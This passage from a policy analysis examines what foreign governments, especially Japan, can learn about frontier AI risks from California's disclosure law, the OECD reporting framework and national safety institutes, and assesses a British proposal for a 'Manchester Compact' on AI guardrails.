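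California's law probably gives outside governments the most information for the least effort. Most frontier developers are American, and the law requires the large ones to publish their safety frameworks and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. Japan and Canada can read these documents without having to pass a law or negotiate with anyone. However, developers send their summaries of risks from internal use only to the state's emergency services office, so that office may know more about the dangers of an unreleased model than the governments of Japan and Canada do.

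Information on incidents is an even bigger gap. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarises a review of 13 developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The reviewers went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They found more information than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not on how often harms and serious incidents occur. The EU and California require reports of serious incidents but receive them privately, so another government would need an agreement with one of those authorities or with the developers to see them.

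The *International AI Safety Report* is more useful for understanding the evidence on AI as a whole than for learning about a particular company. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 OECD blog post by three researchers, cites it on gaps in current knowledge. The post gives the example that advanced AI can help with certain cyber tasks, but it may not be possible to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become as a result.

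The OECD's framework has one clear advantage over the others because it also covers companies like RATP and Malt that don't train frontier models.

### Japan as a reader of the reports

Japan began the Hiroshima process but depends heavily on models trained by foreign companies. When its cabinet adopted the country's first AI plan in December 2025, it warned that Japan was behind other advanced nations, and even some smaller economies, in AI development and that the gap was widening every year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025).

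The government is also a large user of AI. In the second plan, it writes that 180,000 of its employees are using generative AI through a government platform called GENAI. It wants to avoid relying too much on any one company or model, and names autonomous cyberattacks among the risks to national security. The table lists what the government would need to know and where it could find out.

| What Japan needs to know | From the American companies' reports | What its AI Safety Institute can add | What is still missing |
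|---|---|---|---|
| Can a released model help attack critical infrastructure? | Whether the company tests for this, and links to results | Its own tests of the model | Test details that the company keeps private |
| Does a supplier control its AI agents well? | The controls that the company says it uses | Guidance on agents, and tests of the supplier's product | Proof that staff apply the controls |
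| Has a serious incident happened? | How the company generally handles incidents | Incident information from other countries | A duty on developers to tell Japan promptly |
| How capable are unreleased models? | Usually nothing | Tests, if a developer agrees | Guaranteed access |
| How fast will models improve? | Nothing that the form asks for | Trends in its test results | Developers' internal data and forecasts |

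The reports are most useful to Japan when its ministries buy software, because officials can ask suppliers for evidence of the practices their reports describe. Japan's institute could also ask the American and British institutes that tested OpenAI's models about the company's report, since it already exchanges views with both about evaluation and standards. But those two institutes may have promised OpenAI to keep some of the results confidential.

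Staff at Japan's AI Safety Institute can test a model and discover that a company's description of it is wrong, which the OECD doesn't try to do. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the government planned to expand the institute. Under the July 2026 plan, the institute would also evaluate frontier models with national security in mind, study their cyber capabilities, and collect and share information on vulnerabilities and incidents from around the world. The government also wants a way for the results to reach the ministries that write guidelines and run AI systems. There is no sign of a similar route for findings from the OECD reports.

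Much of this is still only planned. The plan includes hiring technical staff and preparing their test environments, so the institute probably can't yet do everything the government wants from it.

Even a much stronger institute would have trouble with unreleased models. For example, Japan's institute couldn't have tested GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided to shelve, without OpenAI's agreement, and Japan's AI law has no penalties to pressure a company into agreeing. The government plans to keep reviewing the law, so this could change, but a Japanese law would still be hard to enforce against a developer whose models and staff are in California.

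Japan may have more influence as a buyer. It could ask each frontier developer that supplies GENAI to send Japan's institute a copy of any serious incident report it files in California or the EU. The developer would already have written the report, so the extra work would be small. It might still refuse, because dozens of other governments could then ask for the same, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

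Some of Japan's needs don't depend on disclosure. The researchers writing for the OECD describe a guide, developed with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, that recommends governments reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and stay able to adapt. Japan plans to use frontier models to look for weaknesses in critical government systems. Fixing a weakness protects a system whichever company's model an attacker uses, and the government can do it without first estimating how likely an attack is. But the government needs access to models about as good as the attacker's, which is another reason for Japan to worry about depending on foreign suppliers.

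### The British proposal for a Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that would cover some of these gaps. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
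- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The proposal doesn't appear to build on the OECD's framework, since the announcement mentions neither the OECD nor the Hiroshima process, though Britain had joined the rest of the G7 in commending the framework six months earlier.

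The second guardrail largely overlaps with the Code's action on sharing information and reporting incidents. The third, on independent checks, goes well beyond the OECD's framework. Burnham also refers to telling "governments and the public", which could allow for a confidential channel of the kind the framework lacks.

Working through the G20 would bring in China and Indonesia, whose companies can't currently file an OECD report. A disclosure agreement that covered DeepSeek and Alibaba could be very valuable. But it would be harder to reach because the G20's members have less in common than the G7's, and they might settle for vaguer wording.

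A new set of standards could also add to the duplication that companies already complain about. The announcement leaves Britain free to reduce this by accepting OECD reports as the basic account of a company's practices and concentrating on incident reports and independent checks.

Before speaking, Burnham had discussed the risks with the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He concluded from these conversations that AI might soon be developed with little or no human involvement. He also asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. As far as the announcement shows, the government relied on its strong institute and direct access to the developers, not on public questionnaires.

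Few governments have that kind of access. Burnham also offered to open up the AI Security Institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, an offer that may matter more to Japan or Canada than another promise of openness from companies. Its value depends on terms Britain has not yet announced, above all whether other governments would see the results of tests on unreleased models and whether developers would have to consent.
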